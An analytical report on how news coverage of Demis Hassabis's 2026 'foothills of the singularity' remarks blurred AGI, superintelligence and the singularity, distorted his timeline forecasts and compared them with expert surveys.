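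Parekh misjudged the intended audience. He concluded that the messages did not yet seem aimed at the general public, shortly after quoting Axios's statement that Hassabis wanted more urgency among "governments, economists and the broader public". He may have been thinking of Hassabis's complaint that the discussion was still confined to technology circles, but Hassabis was describing who was listening and trying to change that.

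### India and the gasping audience

TelecomLive, an Indian trade publication that writes in English, kept the word "foothills" but changed how the scene was described. Its headline referred to remarks by Hassabis that "'stunned' the audience" and ended with the words "This year, we can…"

The headline breaks off in the middle of a quotation and makes it seem as if the audience had been stunned by Hassabis's remark about feeling the change this year. The audience reaction that TelecomLive describes was to the keynote on 19 May. Hassabis said "we can start feeling it now" on 20 May, in his conversation with Mike Allen of Axios. The text under the headline separates the two days correctly.

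TelecomLive's text is only a few sentences long and ends with a link to read more, so it is probably the opening of another outlet's article. It explains the surprise by noting that the technology industry usually keeps such language for "podcasts and late-night X threads", not the main stage of a developer conference. It then reports that Hassabis "doubled down" the next day, which suggests someone had challenged him, although the text mentions no challenge.

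TelecomLive also paraphrased the keynote line slightly inaccurately, writing that Hassabis told developers they were "standing in the foothills of the singularity". The quoted words are correct, but English moves the tense back in reported speech, so a reader will naturally take this to mean "you are standing in the foothills". This loses Hassabis's description of the present as seen from the future. The paraphrase makes his "we" refer to the developers in the hall.

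The reports of gasps come from the two reposted American articles that probably originated at Business Insider. The list of takeaways mentions gasps only from "some in the audience", while *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis Predicts AI Singularity at Google I/O* mentions "gasps in the audience". TelecomLive wrote of "audible gasps from the room", and its headline described the audience as "stunned", in quotation marks, though it quoted no one using the word.

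TelecomLive probably got the detail from the second of the American articles, directly or through another outlet. Both texts link the gasps to the foothills line, pair the keynote with the next day's conversation and quote the same few words from it. If so, each retelling made the reaction sound stronger, from some people gasping to an entire audience in shock.

There is no good reason to doubt that somebody gasped, because the takeaways writer had interviewed developers about the event. Roberto Nickson, who interviewed Hassabis the next day, remembered applause, but the audience could have gasped and then applauded. It is unclear how many people gasped or at which sentence, and the two American accounts disagree about the sentence.

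Neither TelecomLive nor the American article on Allen's conversation cites Google's recording of the keynote. The recording could confirm the gasps more easily than rule them out, because conference broadcasts take most of their sound from the presenters' microphones and might miss a few people gasping near a reporter. Until someone identifies the sound on the recording, "some in the audience" is the safest wording, and only the headline supports "stunned".

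### Where "100 times" came from

The article that linked the gasps to the foothills line is also the earliest to include the claim that AI will be "100 times as impactful" as the Industrial Revolution. It attributes the figure to Hassabis but does not put it in quotation marks. Every's version gives separate factors of ten for impact and speed, which matches what Hassabis said at Stanford the following month. The Stanford Graduate School of Business quoted him predicting that AGI could have "10 times the impact of the Industrial Revolution… 10 times faster."

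Multiplying the two numbers gives 100, but that is the increase in the rate of change, and the total change would be only ten times as large. Suppose the Industrial Revolution brought an amount of change C over T years. Ten times the impact at ten times the speed would be 10C in T/10 years, or 100 times C/T per year. If the Industrial Revolution took a century, Hassabis's forecast amounts to ten Industrial Revolutions in a decade, whereas "100 times as impactful" sounds like a hundred of them.

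The reporter may not have done the multiplication. The machine-written summary on digifella also gives the figure of 100, and it was generated from the recording, not the article. Most likely someone said the number on stage, probably Hassabis. He could have given both factors and then their product, as people often do for emphasis.

In that case, the reporter changed the forecast by leaving out the speed, and the figure of 100 is correct only if speed is included. The reporter and the model may also have each calculated 100 separately, but it is more likely that the number was spoken.

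Neither Digital Today's report nor AInauten News's summary includes the figure. Both relied on Bonifield's article about the keynote, which The Verge published the day before Hassabis spoke to Allen.

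## How headlines merged AGI, superintelligence and the singularity

Translation caused only part of the confusion about what Hassabis predicted. Journalists writing in English also used AGI, superintelligence and the singularity interchangeably. Some called the arrival of AGI the singularity, and some described human-level AI as superhuman. Some defined the singularity as the moment AI passes human intelligence, which is not how Hassabis used the word. Several reported his "foothills" remark as a claim that the singularity was near or had already begun.

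These substitutions have different causes. Hassabis himself had treated AGI and the singularity as the same thing, headline writers had little room, and reporters used a ready-made definition to explain an unfamiliar word.

### AGI's arrival as the singularity

The Indian broadcaster NDTV began the summary above its report on the keynote by saying that Hassabis had announced that "AGI is near, calling it the 'foothills of singularity'". A month later, the website that had reposted the two articles probably written for Business Insider carried Westfield's *Google DeepMind CEO Says We Don’t Have Much Time to Prepare* (2026), on his talk at Stanford. It reports that Hassabis "equated its arrival to the singularity", where "its" refers to AGI.

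The evidence suggests that Hassabis himself linked AGI and the singularity. He had told Bloomberg in January that they were the same, and in the keynote he spoke of AGI's "incredible potential" in the sentence directly before the foothills line, so anyone who heard both sentences would have connected them.

NDTV made the connection seem closer by cutting parts of the speech. Its quotation starts with AGI on the horizon, then moves to "the goal of one day solving all disease" and then to the foothills remark. In Bonifield's account, Hassabis mentioned that goal while discussing drug discovery. NDTV's cut attaches it to AGI, and the article later discusses the supposed link between AGI and solving disease at length.

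Hassabis uses "the singularity" to mean the arrival of AGI, and repeating that usage does little harm if readers know it is his. NDTV's readers did not know this, because the article defined the word differently a few lines later.

### Human-level AI as superhuman AI

Headlines made this substitution before the keynote. On 18 March 2025 Fortune ran a headline in which Hassabis gives humans "just over 5 years before AI will outsmart them", although AGI only has to match people, not outsmart them. In February 2026 The Asia Business Daily, a South Korean newspaper, used the quotation "AGI Must Surpass Human Intelligence" as the headline for the English version of a report from a summit in New Delhi. In the article itself, Hassabis asks only for "the full range" of cognitive abilities, and adds that his definition has never changed.

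Headlines most likely merged these terms by shortening definitions of AGI. Journalists often define AGI with an "or". NDTV describes AI that "matches or surpasses" human capabilities, and Westfield describes AI that performs "at or beyond human levels". Both definitions require only human-level ability, so a headline writer who keeps only the second half describes a much more capable system. Rony's (2025) doctoral dissertation on misleading headlines describes this kind of distortion, in which a headline exaggerates or omits something but contains no outright falsehood, and links it to commercial pressure and readers' limited attention. Translation is another possible cause for the Korean paper, since its English headline was probably translated from Korean.

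"Surpass" is easier to defend than "outsmart". The same Korean headline mentions the Einstein Test, in which a machine has to repeat one of Einstein's discoveries. A system that could do that and everything else people can do would be more capable than any actual person, since nobody has every human talent, but it would still fall short of superintelligence.

Some writers used the vocabulary without making a forecast. *Google I/O 2026*, the list of takeaways from the conference, describes Google as moving closer to "a super-intelligent assistant" with products such as Spark, an agent that can connect to a user's email and carry out tasks. "Super-intelligent" is just praise for a product here, but the article mentions the singularity two paragraphs later.

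### The singularity as the moment AI passes human intelligence

NDTV defined the singularity as a theoretical tipping point at which AI "surpasses human intelligence". It had already defined AGI as AI that matches or surpasses people, so the definitions overlap. Under them, an AGI slightly better than people would mark the singularity, and superintelligence would not be a separate stage.

Stock definitions best explain this substitution, as the reposted articles illustrate. *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis Predicts AI Singularity at Google I/O* defines the singularity as the point when AI "outpaces human intelligence and begins improving itself". The list of takeaways gives the same two conditions in the opposite order. The June article on the Stanford talk drops both and defines the singularity as a point of "no turning back" from a technological breakthrough. The same site thus gave two meanings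 of the word within a month, and neither came from Hassabis.

The reporter gave the June definition outside quotation marks, as an explanation for readers. The site gentic.news later printed the same words inside quotation marks, as part of what Hassabis had equated with AGI, so the definition appeared to be his. The site credits a post on X, which may have added the marks.

Machine Brief's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Foresees the Singularity's Dawn* did something similar without quotation marks. The piece, which closely follows the reposted article on the conversation with Mike Allen, says Hassabis "believes" that the singularity, "a point where AI surpasses human intelligence and self-improves", is not far off. This wording makes the definition part of his belief, whereas the earlier article put it in a separate sentence, so a careful reader could tell that it was the reporter's.

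The glossary at the bottom of the Machine Brief page explains AGI only by spelling out the abbreviation. It also describes attention as a mechanism inside neural networks, although the article uses the word only to report that Hassabis had "captured attention" at the conference. Software probably chose the entries by matching words in the article against a list.

Lack of space is a poor excuse for merging the terms in the body of an article. Bonifield pointed out in half a sentence that Hassabis's definition differs from the familiar one used by Vinge and Kurzweil, and Digital Today repeated the point for Korean readers.

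### The foothills as the singularity itself

The foothills line appears in the takeaways list under the subheading "The singularity is coming". The subheading shortens the line in an ordinary way, dropping the metaphor and Hassabis's "I think" but keeping the singularity in the future. Machine Brief's headline also keeps it in the future, since it describes the dawn as foreseen.

Digital Today's phrase "start of a singularity" implies that the singularity is beginning now. The wording probably comes from translation, because the rest of the article explains Hassabis's use of the term correctly.

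Neither excuse applies to Axios's August article, which opens by reporting that leading AI developers say their technology has arrived at the singularity. The first developer it discusses is Hassabis, but the words it quotes from him are about foothills. Sam Altman and Elon Musk had both said outright that we are in the singularity, and the opening sentence attributes their claim to him too. A fifth cause, then, is that a trend story needs several people to agree.

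Hassabis made the error easier to make. He told Albergotti on the evening of the keynote that the singularity "means the era that we're in", so a reporter relying on that interview could fairly write that Hassabis thought it had begun. But none of these articles cites the interview.

### One article, with the definition changed

The reposted report on the conversation with Allen makes nearly all of these substitutions in about 200 words. It says the singularity is near because powerful agents now build things for people, and it defines the singularity as the point when AI outpaces human intelligence and begins improving itself. It says Hassabis has been making small video games with AI late at night and thinks "we can start feeling it now". It also says he "added" that AGI, which the writer defines as machines about as intelligent as humans, will arrive as soon as 2030.

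On these definitions, the singularity cannot come before AGI, because a machine has to match people before it can surpass them. If AGI arrives in 2030 at the earliest, the singularity cannot come sooner, and nobody could start feeling it in May 2026. Yet the article presents the singularity first, as almost within reach, and AGI second, as a further prediction with a later date.

The evidence does not fit the definition either. An agent that writes a video game does work that used to take a skilled person months. That is a reason to think machines are getting closer to human ability, but it is not direct evidence about whether they can redesign themselves.

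Replacing the reporter's definition with Hassabis's from January mostly resolves both problems. The article would then mean roughly that AGI is near because agents can now do substantial jobs, and that Hassabis expects it as soon as 2030. The two apparent predictions would become one, with a date and a reason, and "We can start feeling it now" would be a remark about noticing AGI's approach. Self-improvement would no longer be part of the prediction.

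Hassabis gave other definitions that week, though, and they change the claim in other ways.

| What "singularity" means | What "the singularity is near" then claims | When |
|---|---|---|
| The reporter's definition: AI outpaces people and begins improving itself | Machines will soon be better than people and will redesign themselves | After AGI, so not before 2030 |
| Hassabis in January: full AGI arriving | AGI is near | About 2030 |
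| Hassabis to Albergotti on 19 May: the present era | "Near" is too weak, because the era has begun | Now |
| Hassabis to Roberto Nickson on 20 May, in paraphrase: the era after AGI | The period that AGI will open is near | From about 2030 |

The January definition best fits the article as a whole, because it explains why Hassabis kept talking about AGI when asked about the singularity. The definition he gave Albergotti fits the "feeling it now" quotation better, and he had given it only the day before. Either way, the only dated prediction in the article headlined *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis Predicts AI Singularity at Google I/O* is about AGI.

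### What he said about self-improvement

The reporter's definition could still accurately reflect Hassabis's views if he believed that machines would soon outpace people and improve themselves but left that out of his own definition. His May interview with Axios is the best evidence, because he talked directly about recursive self-improvement.

In the "soft self-improvement" he described there, coding agents helped engineers build the next models, but systems were not yet improving on their own.

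Coding agents can speed up AI development only so far while people do the rest of the work. Suppose a new model takes 100 days to build, and half of that time goes on coding. If agents make the coding ten times as fast, it takes 5 days instead of 50, and the whole job takes 55. Better agents can shorten it further, but never below 50 days while people do the other half at their old pace. In full recursive self-improvement, the AI does that half too, so the 50-day minimum no longer applies. In August, according to Axios, people were still choosing the research goals, checking the results and overseeing the computing needed for training.

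So the strong reading is wrong as a description of May 2026. It is more accurate as a forecast, since Hassabis expected some form of recursive self-improvement, saying "There'll be clear gains." But he gave no date for it and did not tell Axios that AGI or the singularity depended on it.

Axios's definitions of recursive self-improvement and the singularity moved closer together over the summer. In May it described recursive self-improvement as systems "capable of materially accelerating their own development". In August it used almost the same phrase for the singularity, the moment machines "begin accelerating their own evolution". By then it also had a stricter definition of full recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly helps build more powerful successors under minimal human guidance. Hassabis's soft self-improvement might already count as the singularity under the looser August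 wording, but it would not under the wording in the reposted article, which also requires AI to outpace human intelligence.

*What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), an essay for the DeepMind Institute, treats AGI and superintelligence as different points on a continuum. It lists four routes from one to the other: larger models and more data, new technical paradigms, recursive self-improvement, and better coordination between agents. On this view, AI could pass human intelligence without rebuilding itself, so the reporter's two conditions need not arrive together. Genewein published the essay six months after the keynote and does not speak for Hassabis, but it shows that not everyone at DeepMind uses the merged definition.

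### Whether the merging was unfair to him

The complaint against the reporters is that they attributed a bigger prediction to Hassabis than he had made. Kurzweil's forecasts illustrate the possible difference, since they put the singularity 16 years after human-level machines. Adding that gap to Hassabis's date for AGI, about 2030, would put the singularity in about 2046. An article that uses the usual definition of the singularity and calls it "near" leaves out this gap, and Hassabis had given no view on how long it would be.

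Hassabis is partly responsible for these headlines, however. He chose the word "singularity" after an internal debate, did not define it on stage and later admitted that some of his terms were provocative. A word is provocative because of what people already take it to mean. If the audience had heard "singularity" as a synonym for AGI, which he had already mentioned that afternoon, there would have been nothing to debate and probably no headline. Because he used the usual meaning to get attention, he has little reason to object when reporters print it.

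His beliefs about AGI also bring him closer to the usual meaning than his definitions suggest. He told his Stanford audience in June that AGI would "effectively be a new human era", Westfield reported. By his strict standard, AGI would have every human cognitive ability, so it could do AI research, and companies could run many copies of it day and night. I. J. Good's intelligence explosion needs little more than that to start, so a reporter might reasonably think that anyone who expects Hassabis's kind of AGI in 2030 should expect self-improving machines soon afterwards.

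That inference is plausible but not certain. Many copies of a good researcher would have to share limited computing power, and some experiments take weeks no matter how clever the researcher is. In Albergotti's paraphrase, Hassabis sees greater machine autonomy as a step on a "gradual march toward the singularity", which does not sound like an intelligence explosion.

Reporters who called AGI's arrival the singularity were repeating Hassabis. Those who explained the word with its usual definition were right to do so, but they should have added that he used it differently. Machine Brief and gentic.news went further by presenting other people's definitions as something he believed or said, and his choice of a loaded word does not excuse that.

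### What a slanted headline does to readers

In *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines*, Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2014) tested whether people correct the impression left by a misleading headline when they read the article. The headlines misled by stressing a secondary point, without being plainly false.

In the first experiment described in Pacific Standard's *Poorly Chosen Headlines Can Hurt Your Memory*, 51 undergraduates at the University of Western Australia read invented news stories about burglaries or deaths in natural disasters. In each story the rate had risen slightly in the short term but fallen much more over the long term. Half the students saw a headline that matched the main point, such as "Downward Trend in Burglary Rate", and the other half saw one that described only the recent rise, such as "Number of Burglaries Going Up". In a quiz afterwards,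 the students who saw the misleading headline scored 46 percent on average, against 58 percent for the others.

Headlines affected memory and inference differently. According to a New Yorker passage quoted by StatsChat (2014), readers of the factual stories still drew sound conclusions because the mismatch was obvious enough for them to notice and allow for it. The result was the reverse for opinion articles. Pacific Standard reports no effect on memory, but according to the New Yorker passage, a headline suggesting that genetically modified food was dangerous made readers worse at drawing accurate inferences. 5election's *How Headlines Change the Way We Think* (2015) concludes that subtle misinformation does more damage than the blatant kind, which people see through.

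A second experiment, with 47 students, paired crime stories with a photograph of someone involved. When the headline was about the culprit, students rated photographs of victims and prosecutors less favourably. Ecker and colleagues argue that a headline steers how people interpret the text that follows, and that people struggle to update their memory when the text corrects the headline.

The samples were small, but later and larger experiments on exaggerated headlines had similar results. In *Exaggerated and Questioning Clickbait Headlines and Their Influence on Media Learning*, Carcioppolo, Lun and McFarlane showed American adults an accurate headline, an exaggerated one or one that asked a question, either alone or with the full article. Their first study had 629 participants and used a magazine story headed "White wine has a scary link to skin cancer". People who read the whole article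 under that headline recognised its facts no better than people who saw only the headline. On a comprehension test that asked them to apply the facts to a new case, they did about as well as readers given an accurate headline.

The second study was preregistered and had 1,674 participants and three new stories. One story was about an experiment that had cleared HIV from 30 percent of the test mice, a figure the exaggerated headline left out. On a scale from 0 to 3, people who read a full article with an exaggerated headline scored 0.19 points lower on recognition and 0.17 lower on comprehension than those who read one with an accurate headline. Both differences were small, and neither passed the usual threshold for statistical significance by a wide margin. At least one test question also nearly repeated an exaggerated headline, which may have made the wrong answer more tempting. The study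 extends Ecker's work to a different kind of bad headline, so it is not an exact replication.

Nobody appears to have run such a test on the coverage of Hassabis. A forecast is more like an opinion piece than a burglary report, because the text contains no figure that readers can check it against. A misleading headline may therefore distort readers' inferences more than their memory for details. The reposted article on the conversation with Allen has a further problem, which the experiments did not test. Its second paragraph gives a definition that inflates the headline, and nothing after it shows that Hassabis meant something else, whereas the body of the burglary stories gave the correct trend.

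## Why reports placed AGI anywhere from a few years to decades away

The May coverage could leave readers thinking that AGI was imminent, due in 2030 or decades away. Hassabis gave nearly the same year to everyone who asked, but he phrased his forecast in several ways, and reporters sometimes turned one kind of forecast into another. Some of the other dates they reported came from other people.

### A probability, a range and an earliest date

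In January, Hassabis put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 50 percent. That forecast sets no limit on how long AGI could take if it doesn't arrive by then. Someone who gives those odds may be almost certain of AGI by 2035, or may think the field could be stuck for a century if it misses 2030.

In May Hassabis told Fast Company Middle East that he expected AGI in 2030, "either plus or minus a year", which gives a range of 2029 to 2031. He did not say how sure he was that AGI would arrive within that range.

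Axios then reported that Hassabis saw 2029 "as a possibility", which is an earliest plausible date for AGI. The phrase fits any chance worth mentioning, whether 5 percent or 40 percent.

Some made-up numbers show how far apart these forecasts can be. Suppose that in May Hassabis was 90 percent sure of his range, 2029 to 2031, and thought each year equally likely. He would then give AGI a 30 percent chance of arriving in each of those years, a 5 percent chance of arriving earlier, and a 5 percent chance of not arriving by the end of 2031. The chance of AGI by the end of 2030 would be 65 percent.

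Another person might give even odds of AGI by the end of 2030, as Hassabis did in January, and spread the other 50 percent evenly over the next 25 years. That adds 2 percentage points a year, leaving a 48 percent chance that AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2031. A reporter could fairly write that both people expect AGI around 2030.

Hassabis never gave a breakdown like this, and he may have meant the margin loosely. At Stanford in June he said "maybe like 2030 plus or minus a year", which sounds like a rough guess. But if he meant the margin at all seriously, his forecast changed more between January and May than the year alone suggests. The midpoint stayed about the same, while later dates became much less likely.

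### What "by 2030" leaves out

The phrase "AGI by 2030" implies a deadline that Hassabis did not set. A writer can get it by dropping the "50 percent" from his January forecast or the margin from his May forecast, and readers cannot tell which forecast it came from. Business Chief's report on the Stanford talk, *AGI Could Be Ready by 2030, Says Google DeepMind CEO*, hedges with "could" in the headline, but the text says he expects AGI "to emerge by 2030" just before it quotes him giving the margin.

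Even as a deadline, the phrase can mean either before 2030 begins or before it ends. That one-year difference is as large as the margin Hassabis allowed on either side of his estimate.

*DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis Predicts AI Singularity at Google I/O*, the reposted article on his conversation with Mike Allen, reports that AGI "will arrive as soon as 2030". Taken literally, this makes 2030 the earliest date and allows any later one, so the forecast is weaker than the one he gave that week, even though it sounds urgent.

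The table shows whether each version, read literally, would be correct if AGI arrived in a given year. "By 2030" means by the end of that year.

| Forecast | 2028 | 2029 | 2031 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent by 2030 | Not refuted | Not refuted | Not refuted | Not refuted |
| 2030 plus or minus a year | Wrong | Right | Right | Wrong |
| 2029 is possible | Not refuted | Not refuted | Not refuted | Not refuted |
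| By 2030 | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| As soon as 2030 | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right |

No single arrival date can refute a 50 percent forecast. Readers can check it only by collecting many forecasts that the same person made at 50 percent and seeing whether about half came true.

Retelling a forecast can also widen its margin of error. *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), from the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 (The Paper), gives the Stanford forecast as three to five years, with an error of no more than one year. Three to five years from June 2026 is already roughly 2029 to 2031, so the writer most likely counted the same margin twice, which widens the range to about 2028 to 2032.

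### Where "decades away" came from

In a Fast Company Middle East report from the week of I/O, McCracken wrote that even the technologists most responsible for AI's achievements disagree wildly about when AGI might come. He contrasted Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain who "thinks it's decades away", with Hassabis, who "believes we're already on the cusp".

Searches in English found no report of the I/O remarks that attributed "decades away" to Hassabis. A report in another language may have done so, since the searches did not include equivalent phrases in other languages, but there is no evidence of one.

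Ng gave his view in an interview published on 27 February, nearly three months before the keynote. Inc. reran the interview on 1 March as Fast Company's *Andrew Ng Says AGI Is Decades Away* (2026). PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI* (2026) quotes him as saying that the field is "many decades away from an AI that matches human intelligence", but McCracken left out "many".

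Ng complained in the same interview that some businesses had adopted easier definitions of AGI. That may explain why some executives expect it sooner than he does, but it does not explain his disagreement with Hassabis, whose definition is at least as demanding. Ng defines AGI as AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, such as learning to drive a truck or writing a PhD thesis. *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Hassabis as including the "highest levels of human creativity" in his definition.

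So the two men have similar goals but disagree about how long it will take to reach them. The gaps Hassabis listed at Davos also included learning from a few examples and better long-term memory, and he thought "one or two more breakthroughs" might be enough. Anyone who expects AGI to take decades has to believe either that there are more gaps or that some are much harder to close than he thinks.

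### Other routes to a distant date

Hassabis's own "nowhere near" remark from January could also make AGI seem remote, although it gave no date. In The Verge, Bonifield quoted it before reporting the even odds of AGI by 2030, so readers saw the dated estimate last.

Digital Today reversed the order, giving the 50 percent chance first and continuing "but said, 'We are still a long way from it.'" The "but" makes the second remark sound like a correction of the first. A Korean reader could easily remember that AGI was a long way off and forget the odds, although nothing in the article puts AGI decades away.

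Kahn reported the most distant dates that any of these reports attributed to Hassabis in 2026, writing that Hassabis put human-level AGI at "five to 10 years" away. Counted from January 2026, that is 2031 to 2036. The same article also reports a 50 percent chance "within the decade", which seems to mean by 2030. The two estimates are hard to reconcile, because AGI that is at least five years away cannot arrive by 2030.

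The phrase was probably an old one. In March 2025 Hassabis told NBC News that AGI would likely arrive in the next "five to 10 years", and Fortune (2025) noted that this put 2030 at the early end. Either he repeated the phrase ten months later without adjusting it, or Kahn reused an earlier quotation. Repeating a forecast given as a number of years, rather than as a fixed date such as 2030, moves the predicted arrival later, though Kahn's range still extends only one decade ahead.

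Reports can include a distant date as background on the wider debate without naming anyone who believes it. Fortune (2023) reported that, according to experts, AGI would take "a few years to a few decades", if it was possible at all. Hassabis, the subject of that article, thought it could be "just a few years, maybe within a decade away". In his newsletter on the 2026 remarks, Parekh similarly described a debate over whether AGI was right around the corner or "years if not decades away". Neither writer attributed the longer timeline to Hassabis, but a reader skimming either text would see it near his name.

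The most misleading headline was *Demis Hassabis says AGI is years away*, which a minor news site used for its report on his call to prepare. According to the article, society may have only a few years to get ready, and he regards AGI as a near-term milestone. Without "only a few", the headline suggests that AGI is far off, since people usually say something is years away when they want others to stop waiting for it.

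### How the date came closer

Hassabis said in the keynote that AGI was "just a few years away", and several writers replaced that timeframe with a vaguer phrase, such as McCracken's "on the cusp". The machine-written digifella summary of his session with Allen has "AGI's Imminent Arrival" in its title, although its text gives a date of around 2030. Most readers take "imminent" to mean days or weeks, but an economist may find it a fair description of four years, which is very little time for a government that has to rewrite its employment laws.

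Stanford Graduate School of Business wrote that, according to Hassabis, the future he described was "just around the corner". It supported this with a quotation that begins "Ten years from now", which a reader could mistake for his AGI forecast.

Other reports gave a number but favored the early end of his estimate. Axios wrote that AGI could arrive "in four years — or even sooner", which includes the early side of his margin but omits 2031. In October, after he had shortened his estimate to two to three years, 24matins' headline *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026), or "Demis Hassabis predicts the arrival of AGI as early as 2028", gave only the earliest year.

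Reporters who described AGI as superhuman kept Hassabis's date but attached it to a more powerful system. Other executives had made bolder forecasts. Elon Musk said in January that AGI would arrive in 2026, according to PYMNTS, and Kahn reported that Sam Altman thought the industry was already starting to move past AGI towards superintelligence. This put Hassabis near the middle of the public debate, with Musk and Altman on one side and Ng on the other. He could therefore seem to expect AGI sooner than he did in an article about AI leaders' urgency, or later in one about their doubts.

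### What other forecasters expected

Hassabis expected AGI sooner than most groups of experts did. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting world events, through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It asked them a question about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026, closing the survey eight days before the keynote, and reported the answers in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

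An older, often-quoted survey polled AI researchers in autumn 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, gives the survey's main result, and *Futures of Intelligence* (2026) adds the answer to a second version of the question. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* describes the AGI forecast from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast a narrower milestone, the automation of coding.

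| Who and when | What has to happen | Middle estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | An AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work | Mid-2028 |
| Hassabis, May 2026 | AI has every human cognitive ability | 2030 |
| Metaculus users, February 2026 | AI meets four set conditions | 2033 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can do all tasks better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
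| LEAP superforecasters, April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can fully automate all occupations | 2116 |

The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that could outperform a 90th-percentile professional, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system also had to cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

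This test is demanding, but it differs from Hassabis's. A brilliant system that cost ten times as much as a person would fail it but might still meet his standard. A system might also pass it by doing every existing job well, yet fail his Einstein Test because it could never have discovered relativity.

### How the wording moves the answer

The two dates from the 2023 survey are almost 70 years apart. They ought to be close together, because an occupation is made up of tasks, and machines that could do every task better than people could presumably also do every job. Researchers evidently pictured something different when they read "occupations", perhaps a surgeon or a teacher instead of a list of duties. A journalist who wanted to call AGI distant could have cited the 2116 date from the largest survey in the field.

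The same survey also supports an early date. PYMNTS reported that the researchers gave human-level AI a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047. A 2026 headline could defensibly have said either "Experts say human-level AI could arrive next year" or "Experts say human-level AI is two decades away." PYMNTS gave only the study's publication date, October 2025, so readers could not tell that the answers were two years older. The age matters because the median had moved from 2060 to 2047 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

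LEAP's 2050 date for AGI is conditional. The Forecasting Research Institute first asked experts how likely it was that more than half the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and the median answer was 80 percent. The institute then asked when this would happen, assuming it did. The median answer was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065.

Combining the two answers gives a later date. A typical expert would put the overall chance of AGI at 40 percent by 2050 (80 percent of 50 percent) and 60 percent by 2065 (80 percent of 75 percent), so the chance reaches 50 percent in the late 2050s. This calculation is rough because it treats medians from two questions as one person's views, but it shows that "AGI by 2050", the form used in the institute's own heading, is as much a simplification as "AGI by 2030".

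The panel was also predicting when most experts would agree that AGI exists. Experts may argue for years after a system is built about whether it counts as AGI, so agreement could come later than the technology.

The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) had already corrected a related mistake. In 2025 it reported that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but the question had asked what share of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description when the time came. Someone could be certain that 23 percent of panelists would choose it and also certain that those panelists would be wrong. The institute rewrote the passage after critics pointed this out.

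A forecast with no definition is worse still, because nobody can score it. Lee (2026) makes this complaint about the State of AI Report, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, in the Korean article *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Can the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?"). The report's other predictions for the coming year can be checked, but it does not define AGI. Lee also considers the defence that leaving the definition open may be more honest, since the date depends largely on which definition is chosen. That defence is weaker because the report names a year.

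Fortune (2026) reported in March that some computer scientists avoid the term "AGI" because they consider it impossible to define or measure. Others suspect that companies like the term because a vague goal makes it easy to claim progress. Researchers at Google DeepMind, including Hassabis's co-founder Shane Legg, had just published a proposal for measuring AGI more scientifically.

### Disagreement that a shared definition does not remove

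FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tried to compare named forecasters, including Hassabis, under a single definition: AI can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. The author admits that this definition doesn't quite fit some of their forecasts. The forecasts still differed by many years, although everyone who revised theirs between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

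Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in LEAP's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Most of the forecasts predicted far less than the heads of AI companies were warning about.

According to Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, well-informed people can disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive even if they expect AI's scores on standard tests to rise equally fast. Some of those who expect a longer wait think the scores are a weaker sign of how close machines are to human-level ability. In a survey that asked people to predict AI progress during 2025, those who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later, so the results did not show which group was right about AGI.

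Experts as a whole have underestimated how fast AI would improve, though. LEAP asked its panel to predict the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that AI could complete 80 percent of the time by the end of 2026. The median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the evaluation group METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos had already reached 3.1 hours.

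Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the same pattern when he scored forecasts against 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, as advances they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months.

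This is a reason to give Hassabis's 2030 forecast more weight against LEAP's 2050 than it would get from a count of experts. If the same lag applied to his four years, AGI would arrive between 2030 and 2038. But Todd's rule comes from predictions about the near future and may not hold for a forecast that depends on breakthroughs nobody has made.

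## How later statements were mixed with the May remarks

Hassabis repeated the foothills phrase after the keynote, changing it slightly each time. By late summer it had appeared in a speech, a podcast and an essay, and in October he gave an earlier date for AGI. Some outlets kept these statements separate, while others combined the wording of one with the date or forecast from another.

| Occasion | When people would look back | AGI forecast |
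|---|---|---|
| Google I/O keynote, 19 May | Not stated | "just a few years away" |
| Stanford conversation, same week (published 18 June) | Perhaps ten years later | 2030, plus or minus a year |
| Essay, 14 July | "in the decades to come" | "probably only a few short years away" |
| Wall Street Journal interview, October | 24matins and 澎湃新闻 do not quote the phrase | Two to three years |

The entries in the middle column are guesses about when people will understand what 2026 was, not dates for the singularity.

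### A May conversation with a June date

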